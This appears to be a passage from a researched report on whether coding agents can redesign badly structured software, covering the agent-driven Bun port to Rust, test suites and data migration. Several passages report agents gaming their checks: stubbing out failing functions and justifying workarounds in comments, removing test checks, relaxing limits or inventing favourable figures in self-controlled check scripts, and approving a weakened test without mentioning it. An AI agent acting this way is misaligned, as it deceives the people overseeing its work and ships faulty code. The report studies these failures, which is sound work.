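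Giles Edwards-Alexander found a much larger saving of input tokens, 83 per cent, in the informal test mentioned earlier. His *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) explains how the file in that test came to need refactoring. He noticed an agent that was building an application editing line 4,000 of a single file. The file held all the code for reading and writing data, and every query repeated the same steps for sending a request and decoding the reply. The agent kept adding to the file, which eventually reached 17,155 lines, and never removed the repetition, as one would expect from a reactive agent whose features all work.

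Suppose the refactoring uses roughly as many input tokens as ten ordinary changes did beforehand. Each later change then uses 83% fewer input tokens, so by the thirteenth change the refactoring has saved more tokens than it used. An application under active development could easily need that many changes in a week. But the file was an extreme case, chosen because it was in such a poor state. It also had a clear boundary, so the refactoring could leave the rest of the application alone. Sonar's results suggest that the saving on ordinary code would be much smaller.

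### A redesign with a budget

None of these studies gave an agent a badly structured program it had written, a budget for repairing it, and later tasks to show whether the repair was worthwhile.

SlopCodeBench comes closest to testing whether agents can repair their early architectural mistakes, because its agents choose their own architecture and may rewrite anything at any checkpoint. They had two hours for each run and no limit on spending. But agents given the plain prompt were told that they only needed to solve the specification, and those given the prompt that listed bad habits were told, after the first checkpoint, to focus only on the new features. Stopping to redesign the program would have meant disregarding these instructions, so the low rate of rewriting may reflect the instructions more than the agents' ability.

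Each of the other studies leaves out something different. Deng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues started from programs that people had designed, and told the agents what to change at each step. Some of Deng and colleagues' milestones included large refactorings, but these came from the developers' history and did not repair a bad design that the agent had made. The library designers had no chance to revise a library after other agents had struggled with it in the scored tasks. Edwards-Alexander had a repair made and measured a later change, but he spotted the problem himself and did this only once.

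SlopCodeBench could supply the missing comparison fairly cheaply. Suppose an agent has finished the second checkpoint of the code-search problem, and its tool still treats source files as plain text. Four copies of the program could then go through the remaining checkpoints under different rules:

| Copy | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | Add each feature to the existing code |
| B | Spend up to $5 on a redesign now, without seeing the later specifications |
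| C | Spend up to $5 on a redesign once the third specification has arrived |
| D | Spend up to $5 on a redesign now, after reading all the later specifications |

If C did as well as D, the agent would have lost nothing by waiting, at least on this problem. If B did better than C, thinking ahead would have helped even though the agent didn't know what was coming. If A did as well as the others, the early mistake would not have been worth repairing. Running GPT-5.5 cost an average of $1.51 per checkpoint and $296 for the whole benchmark, so running all 36 problems under all four rules would cost around $1,200 plus the redesigns. The results would still cover only small programs without real users, where a redesign involves little beyond changing the code.

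## Reports of whole codebases rewritten by agents

Agents have also rewritten software that many people already use. The most detailed account is about Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in a year, in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

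Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model he used. His employer therefore gains if readers think the project succeeded. But the code is public, and people outside Anthropic have tested it.

### Eleven days in May

In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves, while the JavaScript engine inside Bun reclaims its own memory automatically. Bun's developers kept making mistakes where the two met. The program would use memory it had already released, release it twice, or never release it. Rust's compiler rejects most code that makes the first two mistakes, and Rust normally releases memory automatically when the program has finished with it.

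Sumner writes that choosing a language was until recently a "one-way decision" for a project like his. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it, with no time for new features or fixes. He decided instead to spend a week finding out whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do it.

Sumner himself decided that the agents would translate everything at once and that the Rust would follow the Zig as closely as possible. He had done something similar by hand when he started Bun as a line-by-line port of part of another tool. He then spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents also recorded in a table how long the memory for each field of every data structure had to remain valid. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three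 files before translating all 1,448.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two reviewed it, and a fourth made the corrections. About 64 agents were working at once at the peak. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning and were told to find ways the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that it released a block of memory that a library was still going to use.

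The process went wrong several times, and each time Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the main run, agents sharing one copy of the project started undoing each other's work, so he forbade the commands responsible. When he later asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments excusing their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

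His records of code changes and test runs give a rough timetable.

| Work | Dates |
|---|---|
| Porting guide, memory table and trial | From 3 May |
| Translating the files and removing dependency cycles | 4–5 May |
| Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors | 6 May |
| Getting Bun to start, and running its tests on one machine | 6–8 May |
| Passing the tests on six platforms, and cleaning up | 8–14 May |

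The first complete draft took less than two days, and none of it worked. The agents needed eight more days to make it run and pass the tests. So even when agents did nearly all the work, most of the time went into correcting and checking the code.

The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $0.31 per line of Zig. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Anthropic paid less, because it sells tokens at a profit. But the figure leaves out Sumner's own time and everything the team did between 14 May, when he merged the new code, and the release.

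### What the tests missed

Sumner merged the code once every test passed. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they did not need translating. Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted none of them. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained some tests had been changed in ways that let the Rust version pass. Both claims could be true, because a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted. The original pull request mentions repairs to unreliable tests, which would be a legitimate reason for some of the edits.

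By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an assertion (a statement that checks an assumption) runs in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent that the agents chose does not run in released versions, and neither does any code inside it. One such assertion contained a step Bun needed to refresh web pages during development, so the feature worked in the developers' own builds but broke for some users.

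Another regression came from a temporary value that the agents never replaced. Bun keeps long file names in blocks of memory, and the Zig version used blocks of 2,048 entries. An agent set the block size to 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This reduced the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. It also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, which counted one entry too many.

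### A new language on the old architecture

Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thought on the day of the merge that programming languages were ceasing to lock projects in, and that Bun could now move to "probably any language they want in roughly a week or two."

The port does count against the view that harmful early choices are permanent. Sumner had treated the language as fixed for five years, and he reversed the decision in less than two weeks. But he deliberately kept Bun's architecture. *I've Given Up on Bun*, by Hulk in Public, quotes the request to merge the code, in which the developers describe the codebase as otherwise largely the same. Keeping the architecture let reviewers compare each Rust file with its Zig original, and it meant the team could still find its way around the program. A redesign would have lost the first advantage and probably much of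 the second.

Keeping the architecture also limited what Bun gained from Rust. Programmers can mark a piece of Rust as "unsafe", which lets it do things the compiler cannot fully check. In July about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks. Most of these blocks were single lines that handled a pointer from C++ or called a C library, and Bun still depends on both. The team left much of the restructuring until after the move to Rust, and expects to reduce the number of unsafe blocks as it gradually refactors the translated code.

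The agents did change one part of the structure. The Zig code had compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted about 100 separate units, which Rust calls crates, so that the program would compile faster. Rust does not allow crates to depend on each other in a cycle, and the old code contained cycles. Sumner had tried to prepare for this just before the port but had not done enough. He then had agents work out and record where each piece of code involved in a cycle should go, and a second run of agents moved the code afterward. Once the cycles were gone, the compiler could get far enough to report the 16,000 errors.

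The project's best evidence that agents can repair an architecture is that they removed the cycles from a program of half a million lines within about two days. However, Sumner gives no measure of how much the structure improved, and a crate can still contain cycles among its own files. The agents also had an unusually clear goal, because the compiler rejects any cycle between crates. It cannot detect that a crate does too many jobs or that two crates should be merged.

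Sumner chose the target, and agents planned the changes before making any. After that, the agents mostly responded to error messages one at a time. Thillen and colleagues found that a written plan helped GPT-5.2 on changes much smaller than these, and Sumner seems to have reached the same conclusion from experience.

### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley created Zig and had followed Bun's development for years. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) admits that he had not expected the technology to manage the port, but he disputes many of Sumner's claims about it. He asks why anyone should trust the tests to check a million lines of new code when the same tests had missed so many bugs in the Zig version.

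The tests only had to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version in the cases they covered. Sumner relied mainly on Rust's compiler to prevent memory bugs. This weakens Kelley's objection, but the objection still holds for any behaviour that no test covered, as the 19 regressions show. Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed. Agents reviewed every line, and Sumner compared many files with their originals himself, but no person read the whole million lines.

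Kelley also thinks the port gets credit for unrelated work. Sumner attributes a speed increase of 2 to 5 per cent to optimising code across languages, which Kelley says Zig had always supported. Much of the reduction in Bun's file size also came from work that the team could have done in Zig. Sumner's figures partly support this, since the translation alone saved between 3.8 and 6.8 MB and later work saved the rest. The released macOS program is about 1 MB larger than the last Zig version.

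His broader argument is that Bun's bugs came from rushing out features without taking time to clean up. If so, Sumner should have changed how the team worked instead of replacing the language. But one memory leak suggests that the language did matter. The old version leaked about 3 MB each time a program used Bun to bundle its files, and after 2,000 builds it held 6.7 GB. The Rust version levelled off at 0.6 GB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but never merged the attempt, partly because Zig made it hard to be confident that every piece of code freed its memory.

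Kelley describes the old codebase as "hacks on top of hacks", while Gergely calls Bun well engineered. Neither offers a measurement. If Kelley is right, the agents have reproduced a bad architecture in a better language, and any problems it causes have yet to appear.

He also asks how long the Rust version takes to compile, a figure missing from Sumner's post. The Zig compiler, at about 600,000 lines, builds from scratch in 16 seconds on his machine. Slow compilation would make every later change take longer, including those that agents make.

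### How the Rust version has fared

Anthropic included the new Bun in a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, released on 17 June. Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10 per cent faster on Linux, but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun inside it. The new Bun was therefore running on many computers before its public release.

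Prisma, a company that hosts JavaScript and TypeScript applications, had two serious problems with the old version. In one test, a program repeatedly read the same stored file and discarded it. The old version was using more than 900 MB of memory after about 96 rounds and eventually ran out, while the Rust version stayed below about 120 MB for 4,096 rounds. Prisma also pauses idle applications, and under the old version a restored application could wait forever on database connections that had died during the pause. In Prisma's tests, the Rust version recovered. Prisma claims only that these particular faults went away, and it notes that people still have to review the translated code and rework parts of it.

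Tero Piirainen, who had moved all his development to Bun, was less happy. Just before the release, he listed Bun's broken promises in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. According to Piirainen, Sumner first announced version 1.4 for 7 July and then postponed it repeatedly. Meanwhile, users had gone three months without a stable release, the longest gap since 2022, and more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision.

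Version 1.4 came out on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. The release also contained many new features, so the delay does not measure how much time the port added. Sumner had rejected an ordinary rewrite because it would leave users without improvements for a year, but users who stayed on stable versions still waited more than three months. The 11 days covered the rewrite only until the tests passed.

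*Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), the release announcement from Sumner's team, reports more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, along with large savings in memory and processor time. The port accounts for only some of this. For example, the team had also changed how Bun allocates memory, and version 1.3 came out long before the port. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) followed two weeks later with another 202 fixes, and version 1.4.3 added 166 more on 10 October. These totals mix old faults with new ones, so they do not show how many faults the port caused.

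The developers now check Bun with more than its tests. An agent continuously feeds the same inputs to the new version, the last Zig version and Node.js, the program Bun aims to replace, and looks for differences. Version 1.4.3 includes a tool for finding type errors in TypeScript, ported from a Microsoft program. The port passes all 51,210 official checks, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, considers such tests insufficient for a program this complex, and the team also compared its output with the original's on 72 deliberately misconfigured projects.

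This method suits a port well, because the old program's output is the right answer for almost any input. After a redesign, it works only where the behaviour is supposed to stay the same. If the clinic compared its old and new booking services, the results would differ for exactly the appointments the redesign was meant to correct.

### An identifier too short, and a compiler hard to extend

Developers at Google had to undo an early decision to store identifiers in the company's advertising software as 32-bit integers, which run out after about two billion values. Code throughout the system relied on that size. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers carried out 39 migrations in a year with the help of a language model. Software located code that might need changing, the model edited it, and the developers checked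 and completed the result. They submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, and the model wrote 69 per cent of the edits.

This migration is much closer to the clinic's mistake than a change of language is, because a great deal of code depended on a value that had the wrong form. The developers estimated that it took half as long with the model as earlier migrations had by hand, a much smaller reduction than Sumner's estimate of 11 days instead of a year. The models were older, so current agents would probably write a larger share of the edits. But the developers also had to find the right places in an enormous codebase, check the results and fix what the model got wrong. They did not have to think hard about the new design, since the obvious replacement for a 32-bit number is a 64-bit one.

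The agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler, described at the start, had no old code to translate. The project still cost about $0.20 per line, close to Bun's $0.31. Carlini used GCC, another compiler, both for comparison and to divide the work. When the agents first tried to build the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini then had GCC build a random selection of the kernel's files and the new compiler build the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had built, so different agents could look for different bugs.

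The compiler's limits are more relevant to early mistakes than its success. Part of the startup code for one kind of processor has to fit into 32 KB, but the new compiler's version exceeded 60 KB, so GCC compiles that part instead. The programs it compiled also ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried to remove such limits, and breakages followed. This is a warning for the reactive position, because agents were changing code that agents had designed. The breakages do not show that the architecture was at fault, because the model, which was older than the one that translated Bun, may have reached the limit of its ability.

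None of the three projects redesigned a whole program. The closest may be the redesign of parts of Bun after the port. On a Mac, the old version used one thread (a separate line of execution) for each internet address lookup, so 500 simultaneous lookups needed 513 threads. The new design shares one connection to the operating system and needs about nine. The team also replaced Bun's system for moving data in small pieces, and the new one passes every test in a public suite that browser makers use.

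Agents probably did much of this. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits from Bun's automated contributor in one month, compared with 790 from Sumner. But the announcement does not say who chose the new designs. Each change also stayed behind an existing interface, like Beck's repair of the insurance system, so the rest of Bun did not have to change.

### Which rewrites people write about

Sumner did not expect the port to work when he began it. According to Techzine, he told readers of Hacker News, a discussion site, on 5 May that the fuss was exaggerated and that the code might never become part of Bun. If the tests had kept failing, he could have deleted the new code and written nothing about it. Outsiders would still have known about the attempt, because his porting guide had reached Hacker News while the agents were working, but a company that abandons an attempt inside a private repository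 has little reason to mention it.

If teams report their successes more often than their failures, published accounts will make agents look more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 teams ask agents to rewrite a large program and 10 succeed. If every successful team writes about it but only one in 20 of the others does, readers will see 10 successes and four or five failures. They would conclude that about 70 per cent of attempts work, when the true figure is 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

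One success is enough to prove that agents can port half a million lines, however many other attempts failed, but it is almost no evidence of an owner's chances with a different program. The benchmarks in the earlier sections are better evidence for that because they include failures, although their tasks were much smaller. Google's report also covers a year of migrations instead of a single success, but Google still decided whether to publish it.

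The interests of the people who publish these reports add to the problem. Anthropic employed both Sumner and Carlini and sells the models they used. Both were frank about what went wrong, and much of what is known about the failures comes from them. But a company that sells a coding agent has an obvious reason to publicize successes more than failures.

The published cases also had unusual advantages. Gergely lists three things that repeating the Bun port would require: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) credits the result to careful procedure, such as the written guide and the trial run, rather than to a single clever prompt. Many programs badly need a rewrite because nobody understands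 them and they have few tests.

A weak test suite also makes success harder to judge. Bun's developers knew about 19 regressions because many people ran the new version and reported what broke. If the clinic's agent rewrote the booking service and lost an undocumented safeguard, the service's tests would probably still pass, and the clinic might report the rewrite as a success.

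## Evidence on whether tests protect a redesign or preserve the old design

People who put off design decisions rely on tests to show that a later redesign has broken nothing. A regression test compares a program's current behaviour with results that someone previously recorded as correct. That comparison suits refactoring, which should leave behaviour unchanged. But a redesign that corrects a mistake has to change some behaviour, so some of the tests' expected results will also be wrong.

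### Three tests at the clinic

Suppose the clinic is in Los Angeles and its booking service has three tests that involve time.

The mock test checks the staff page on its own. It replaces `get_time` with a mock, a stand-in that always returns 09:00, and passes if the page shows 09:00.

The storage test books an appointment for nine o'clock and checks that the saved record reads "09:00".

The patient test is a black-box test, so it uses only the web pages. It books a 9:00 video appointment for a patient in New York and checks that her page shows 12:00, because New York is three hours ahead.

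An agent then redesigns the service to support several time zones. The correct version saves "09:00 America/Los_Angeles" and replaces `get_time` with `get_start`, which returns both the time and the zone. A half-finished version saves the same record but keeps `get_time` as a compatibility layer, which the web pages still call.

| Test | Old design | Half-finished redesign | Correct redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
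| Mock test | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Storage test | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Patient test | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The mock test fails on the correct version because the staff page no longer calls the function that the test replaces. It passes on the half-finished version because the page still calls the old function, which is exactly what is wrong with that version. The storage test breaks as soon as the record changes, whether or not the rest of the work is right. An agent that kept whichever version passed the most tests would keep the old design. (If the agent had put the zone in a separate field, the storage test would have passed on all three versions and done no harm.)

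Only the patient test separates the correct version from the other two. The clinic's agent had no reason to write it in the first year, when every patient lived in the same zone. But the agent could write it from the new request as soon as another clinic joined, without foresight, which gives some support to the reactive position.

But the patient test covers only one kind of booking. None of the three tests would fail if the new version took a minute to list a day's appointments for 300 clinics, let two patients book the same slot at the same moment, or mishandled 01:30 on the night the clocks go back, when that time occurs twice.

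### When a correct change breaks the tests

Small refactorings seldom break tests. In *Does Refactoring Break Tests and to What Extent?*, Kashiwa, Shimizu and colleagues examined the histories of eight Java projects. For each refactoring, they ran the tests from just before the change on the code from just after it. Only 135 of the 5,478 affected tests (2.5 per cent) broke. Renaming a class broke 10 of 32 tests, while changes to local variables broke none. Of the 135 broken tests, 132 no longer compiled, mostly because they referred to something by its old name or location. The other three received an unexpected value.

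These figures should reassure anyone who refactors in small steps, but they are much less informative about a redesign. The researchers excluded 6,314 tests, more than they kept, because several refactorings had affected each one at once and they could not tell which was responsible. They found that two popular code editors could have automatically updated 111 of the 135 broken tests, all of which broke after something was moved or renamed. The editors could not have prevented the other 24 breaks, which happened when a developer changed what a function receives or returns. The clinic's redesign makes this kind of change, since `get_start` returns a zone as well as a time.

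Agents also add mocks more often than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 2,168 repositories and found that 36 per cent of agents' commits to test files added mocks, compared with 26 per cent of other commits. The figures don't show how many of these mocks were unnecessary, because the researchers counted names containing words like "mock" and "fake", and programmers often have a good reason to use a mock, such as avoiding a slow database. A mock is useful only while it behaves like the part it replaces. If an agent changes the real part but doesn't update the mock, a test can pass when the program is broken or fail when it is correct.

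Since a correct redesign breaks some tests, the agent has to be free to change them. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that adding a test is largely a self-contained job, whereas changing or deleting one requires understanding what it checks and why it should change. One of the three unexpected values in Kashiwa and colleagues' data arose because a developer changed the type of list that a function returned, and the new type put the entries in a different order. The test correctly failed, but the project fixed the fault only after merging the change. An agent that had just updated forty tests with outdated names could easily have changed this test to accept the new order as well.

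An agent can also pass by weakening a test it should have satisfied. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a search for signs of this, which found that agents had removed checks from existing test files, though a removed check may be obsolete. In *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design*, Wang and Liu (2026) asked agents to design systems within limits on resources and speed. When the agents controlled the scripts that checked their designs, some relaxed the limits or invented favourable figures instead of fixing the flaw in the design. This stopped when a separate program did the checking, although the agents still failed in other ways.

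A second agent may not notice that a test has become weaker. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes an invented case in which Claude Opus 5.5 took over work after a failing test had become more lenient. Claude read the code and the test, ran everything, and approved the result. The test file's history would have revealed the change, but Claude did not mention it. This single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does suggest that reviewers of a redesign should check what changed in the tests before checking whether they pass.

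The agent must be able to edit some tests to make the correct redesign at the clinic, but if it can edit all of them, there is no independent check on its work. The owner could let the agent rewrite the mock test and the storage test but require permission for any change to the patient test. This resembles Kiro's advice to discard unit tests and keep tests of external behaviour. The owner's rule works only if someone has decided which tests the agent may rewrite without permission.

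### Tests that turn a mistake into a requirement

A badly structured program often has few tests. *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Refactoring on Regression Testing* (Rachatasumrit and Kim, 2012) found that existing tests covered only 22 per cent of the refactored methods and fields in three Java projects. A common remedy is to run the old program, record what it does, and require the new version to do the same. Programmers call these checks characterisation tests. They need no specification, and an agent can produce hundreds of them in an afternoon.

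*RefAgent* (2025) describes a refactoring system that works this way. Before changing a Java class, it finds the developers' own tests and generates more from the original program. If the refactored class still fails these tests after several attempts, the system restores the original class. This rule is sensible for refactoring, but it would block a redesign like the clinic's. Such a generator would write the storage test, and the system would then discard the change that adds time zones.

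A characterisation test may match the old program's behaviour even where that behaviour is wrong. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens when language models write tests from faulty code. They took 318 Java methods with real bugs that developers had later fixed, and had 11 models write tests from either the faulty or the fixed version. They ran every test on both versions. A test that passes on the faulty version and fails on the fixed one encodes the bug as expected behaviour.

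One of the bugs was in a function that compares two pieces of text. It reported that two copies of "abc" were different if the program stored them in different kinds of object. A model given this code wrote a test that required the wrong answer.

| Average over all models | Tests written from faulty code | Tests written from fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that require the bug | 3.84% | 0.46% |
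| Tests that expose the bug | 2.98% | 8.51% |

Models that saw the faulty code were therefore slightly more likely to write a test that required the bug than one that caught it. The percentages are small because most tests of a faulty method never reach the fault. A model wrote at least one test that required the bug for about 62 of the 318 methods, or a fifth. Using a stronger model did not help. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests when shown fixed code also tended to write the most misleading tests when shown faulty code, probably because they read the code more accurately.

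About 94 per cent of the characterisation tests that passed on faulty code also passed on the fixed version, so nearly all of them described behaviour worth keeping. Every method in the experiment also had a known bug, whereas most methods in a working program presumably don't. An agent could safely use these tests to flag changes in behaviour for review. If 6 out of 100 fail after a redesign, somebody has to work out whether each failure is a new fault or the removal of an old mistake. Treating all 100 as requirements would preserve the old mistakes.

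The problem gets worse when the same model writes both the code and the tests, as the clinic's agent did. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected wrong solutions that five models had written to short programming tasks, selecting the hardest to catch for each task. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as its faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. Giving the model both the description and the code was hardly better than giving it only the code.

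Neither more tests nor higher code coverage helped. Tests from both settings ran over 95 per cent of the lines in the programs. The tests that models wrote with the code in view often triggered the faulty behaviour more frequently than the others, but still passed when the output was wrong. An owner who sees that an agent's tests cover 97 per cent of a program therefore knows almost nothing about whether those tests would detect a mistake in it.

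Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests takes little effort, and Zhao and colleagues tried a way to do it when no description of the code exists. A model first wrote a short specification from the faulty code. It was told to describe what the code was meant to do and not to quote it, since the code might contain bugs. The model that wrote the tests saw only this specification. On average, the tests exposed the bug in 73 methods, up from 45, and the number of methods with a misleading test fell from 62 to 48. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model saw both the specification and the code.

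None of this would have helped the clinic in its first year, because the original request didn't mention time zones and tests written from it would have contained the same assumption as the code. Once the second clinic joins, the new request does mention time zones, so an agent that writes tests from it without looking at the old code has a good chance of producing something like the patient test.

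People do not necessarily write better tests than models. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that tests written by a model with relevant context detected 69 per cent of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while human-written tests detected 17 per cent. The comparison probably favours the model, because bugs in a project's history have usually got past the project's own tests. Still, an agent that knows what a program is supposed to do can write useful tests for it just before a redesign, when they are needed most.

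### Behaviour that nobody thought to check

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) contains the best measurement of what tests miss. Differential fuzzing runs two versions of a program on the same large set of automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs, much as Bun's developers do, so nobody has to know the correct outputs in advance.

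Dristi and Dwyer had six models either simplify or speed up short Python programs from three standard benchmarks. They told the models to return the original unchanged if they could not improve it safely. After discarding results that would not compile or took too long, they had 3,538 refactorings. They ran each refactoring and its original on the same 1,000 or 2,000 inputs, and counted the program's behavior as changed if any output differed. Then they checked whether the benchmark's own tests would have caught the change.

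| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Refactorings | Changed behaviour | Changes that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (21%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (22%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22%) |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (22%) |

The tests caught nearly four fifths of the refactorings that changed what the program does. But an owner sees only the refactorings that pass, and about 7 per cent of those (202 of 2,807) had changed the program's behaviour, assuming that all 2,605 refactorings that preserved it passed. APPS had seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, yet its tests missed just as large a share of the behaviour changes. Its longer programs may explain some of this, and Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code.

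The models were weak by current standards. GPT-4o changed behaviour least often, in 19 per cent of its refactorings, and Codestral most often, in 35 per cent. A current agent that can run code would surely do better. The programs were also tiny compared with a booking service, and models changed behaviour more often in the longer ones. The share of behaviour changes that the tests missed carries over best, since it depends more on the tests than on the model. But a better model probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, and those that remain may be harder for tests to catch.

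The fuzzer compared only outputs, so it would miss refactoring problems that don't affect them, most commonly slower code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes in which agents had fixed performance problems. Only 37 per cent changed any test file, and 7 per cent touched a file whose name marked it as benchmark or performance code. The count relies on file names, so it may miss some checks. An earlier study of human fixes found test changes in only 15 per cent. Speed was the whole purpose of the agents' changes, so an agent redesigning the clinic's time format would have even less reason to add a test that the day's appointments still load quickly.

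Faults that depend on timing are even harder to catch with tests. The new version may double-book two patients only when they click within a few thousandths of a second of each other, and a test that makes one request after another will never reproduce that. The old version may have prevented double-booking by accident, for example by saving bookings one at a time.

### Stronger checks, and what each one needs

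Defenders of late redesign can reply that this evidence supports writing better tests, which now takes much less effort with agents. They can choose from several kinds of tests.

A black-box test like the patient test still works after a change of structure, and Bun's TypeScript tests still worked even after a change of language. Such tests need a way to run the whole program, so they take longer than unit tests. Their failures are also harder to trace. If the patient in New York sees 09:00, the fault could be in the store, the booking rules or the page.

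Property-based tests deal better with rare inputs. The tester states a rule that must always hold, and a program generates inputs that might break it. A rule for the clinic might be that the patient's page and the staff page always refer to the same moment, whatever time zones the two people are in. Testing this rule on thousands of random dates and places would probably find the night when 01:30 occurs twice. But somebody has to think of the rule and decide what to vary. If the generator only produced patients in Los Angeles, the old design would satisfy the rule.

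Running the old and new versions side by side needs no rules and can find changes that nobody imagined, but it does need valid inputs. Dristi and Dwyer relied on descriptions of what each program could accept, drafted by a model and checked by people. That is manageable for a function that takes two numbers, but a booking service also has stored records, a clock and other users, and both versions have to start from the same state. To exclude the differences that the redesign is meant to cause, the clinic could compare only bookings where everyone is in Los Angeles. Both versions should show patients and staff the same times for those bookings, so any difference is suspicious. The patient test and the rule about matching moments would have to cover bookings that involve anyone elsewhere.

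Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes small deliberate faults in the program, one at a time, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests to see whether any of them fails. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) applied this to 271 tasks in which agents had changed existing projects. Of 1,962 deliberate faults in the changed code, the projects' existing tests caught 45.6 per cent, the agents' new tests caught 68.1 per cent, and the tests that the benchmark uses to judge the tasks caught 77.1 per cent.

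Agents' tests can therefore add a good deal of protection. But they caught only 31 per cent of the faults in code that the agents had changed unnecessarily, compared with 73 per cent in code that the task required. In a redesign that touches forty files, the less well-tested code could make up most of the work.

Mutation testing needs a lot of computing time, because the tests have to run again for each fault, and somebody has to write tests for the faults that get through. It is also the check most likely to mislead the clinic, because it measures how well the tests detect changes to the present behaviour, even when that behaviour is a mistake. If the tool altered the old code to save "09:01", the storage test would fail, so it would get an excellent score for preserving the original mistake. The result is useful before a refactoring, and also before a redesign if somebody has first decided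 which behaviour should stay.

More tests also do not necessarily make refactoring easier. *Testability Refactoring in Pull Requests* (2023) cites an experiment with 42 people in which having unit tests did not make refactoring faster or better. But the main purpose of the tests is to catch mistakes, which neither speed nor the quality of the finished code measures directly.

### Choosing where to test

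All of these checks except mutation testing work best at a boundary that stays the same while everything behind it changes, and the clinic has to choose that boundary. A test that reads the web page breaks whenever somebody rearranges it. A test that reads the data the service sends to the page survives a new layout, but it requires the data to keep the same format. If the service sends each appointment time as "09:00", every test at that boundary requires a time without a time zone, just as the storage test does, even though none of them checks the program's internals.

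The boundary also determines what anyone can test. If the booking service reads the computer's clock directly in a dozen places, it is hard to test how it behaves on the night the clocks change. Having every part of the service get the time from one function makes this easier, because a test can set that function to return any time. A lot of later code depends on this choice, so it is an architectural decision, and an agent that reacts only to failing tests has no reason to make it well.

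An agent can often make this choice well without predicting later changes. Getting the time from one replaceable function is a common convention, like storing a time zone, and a model's training data contains many examples of it. If the first agent ignored the convention, a later one can still introduce it before the redesign begins, but it has to edit those dozen places before there are tests to check the edits. The safest order is to make that small change first, on its own, compare the old and new versions on ordinary bookings, and only then write the tests for the larger change. An agent that works by fixing failing tests would not choose this order unprompted, because no tests are failing at the start.

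## Experience with changing live data and published interfaces

The clinic's redesigned code can pass every test while the database still holds a year of appointments in the old format. The agent has to convert those records while patients keep booking, moving and cancelling appointments. Other companies' programs may also read the clinic's schedule and depend on the old format. Easier code editing helps least with this part of the rework, which programmers had learned a good deal about before coding agents existed.

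### Why stored data is harder to change back

Version control keeps every earlier state of the code, so an agent can undo a redesign in seconds by restoring the old files. A database has backups too, but it keeps changing after each one. Suppose 300 clinics use the service, each takes ten bookings an hour, and the new version goes live at 08:00. If somebody finds a serious fault at 14:00, patients will have made 18,000 bookings since the switch, and restoring the 08:00 backup would delete them all. Restoring only the old code may not help, because it can't read records in the new form.

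Bugs also last longer in data. Correcting a web page that shows the wrong time ends the problem, but if the booking rules save the wrong time, the records stay wrong after the rules are fixed, and somebody has to find them and work out the right values.

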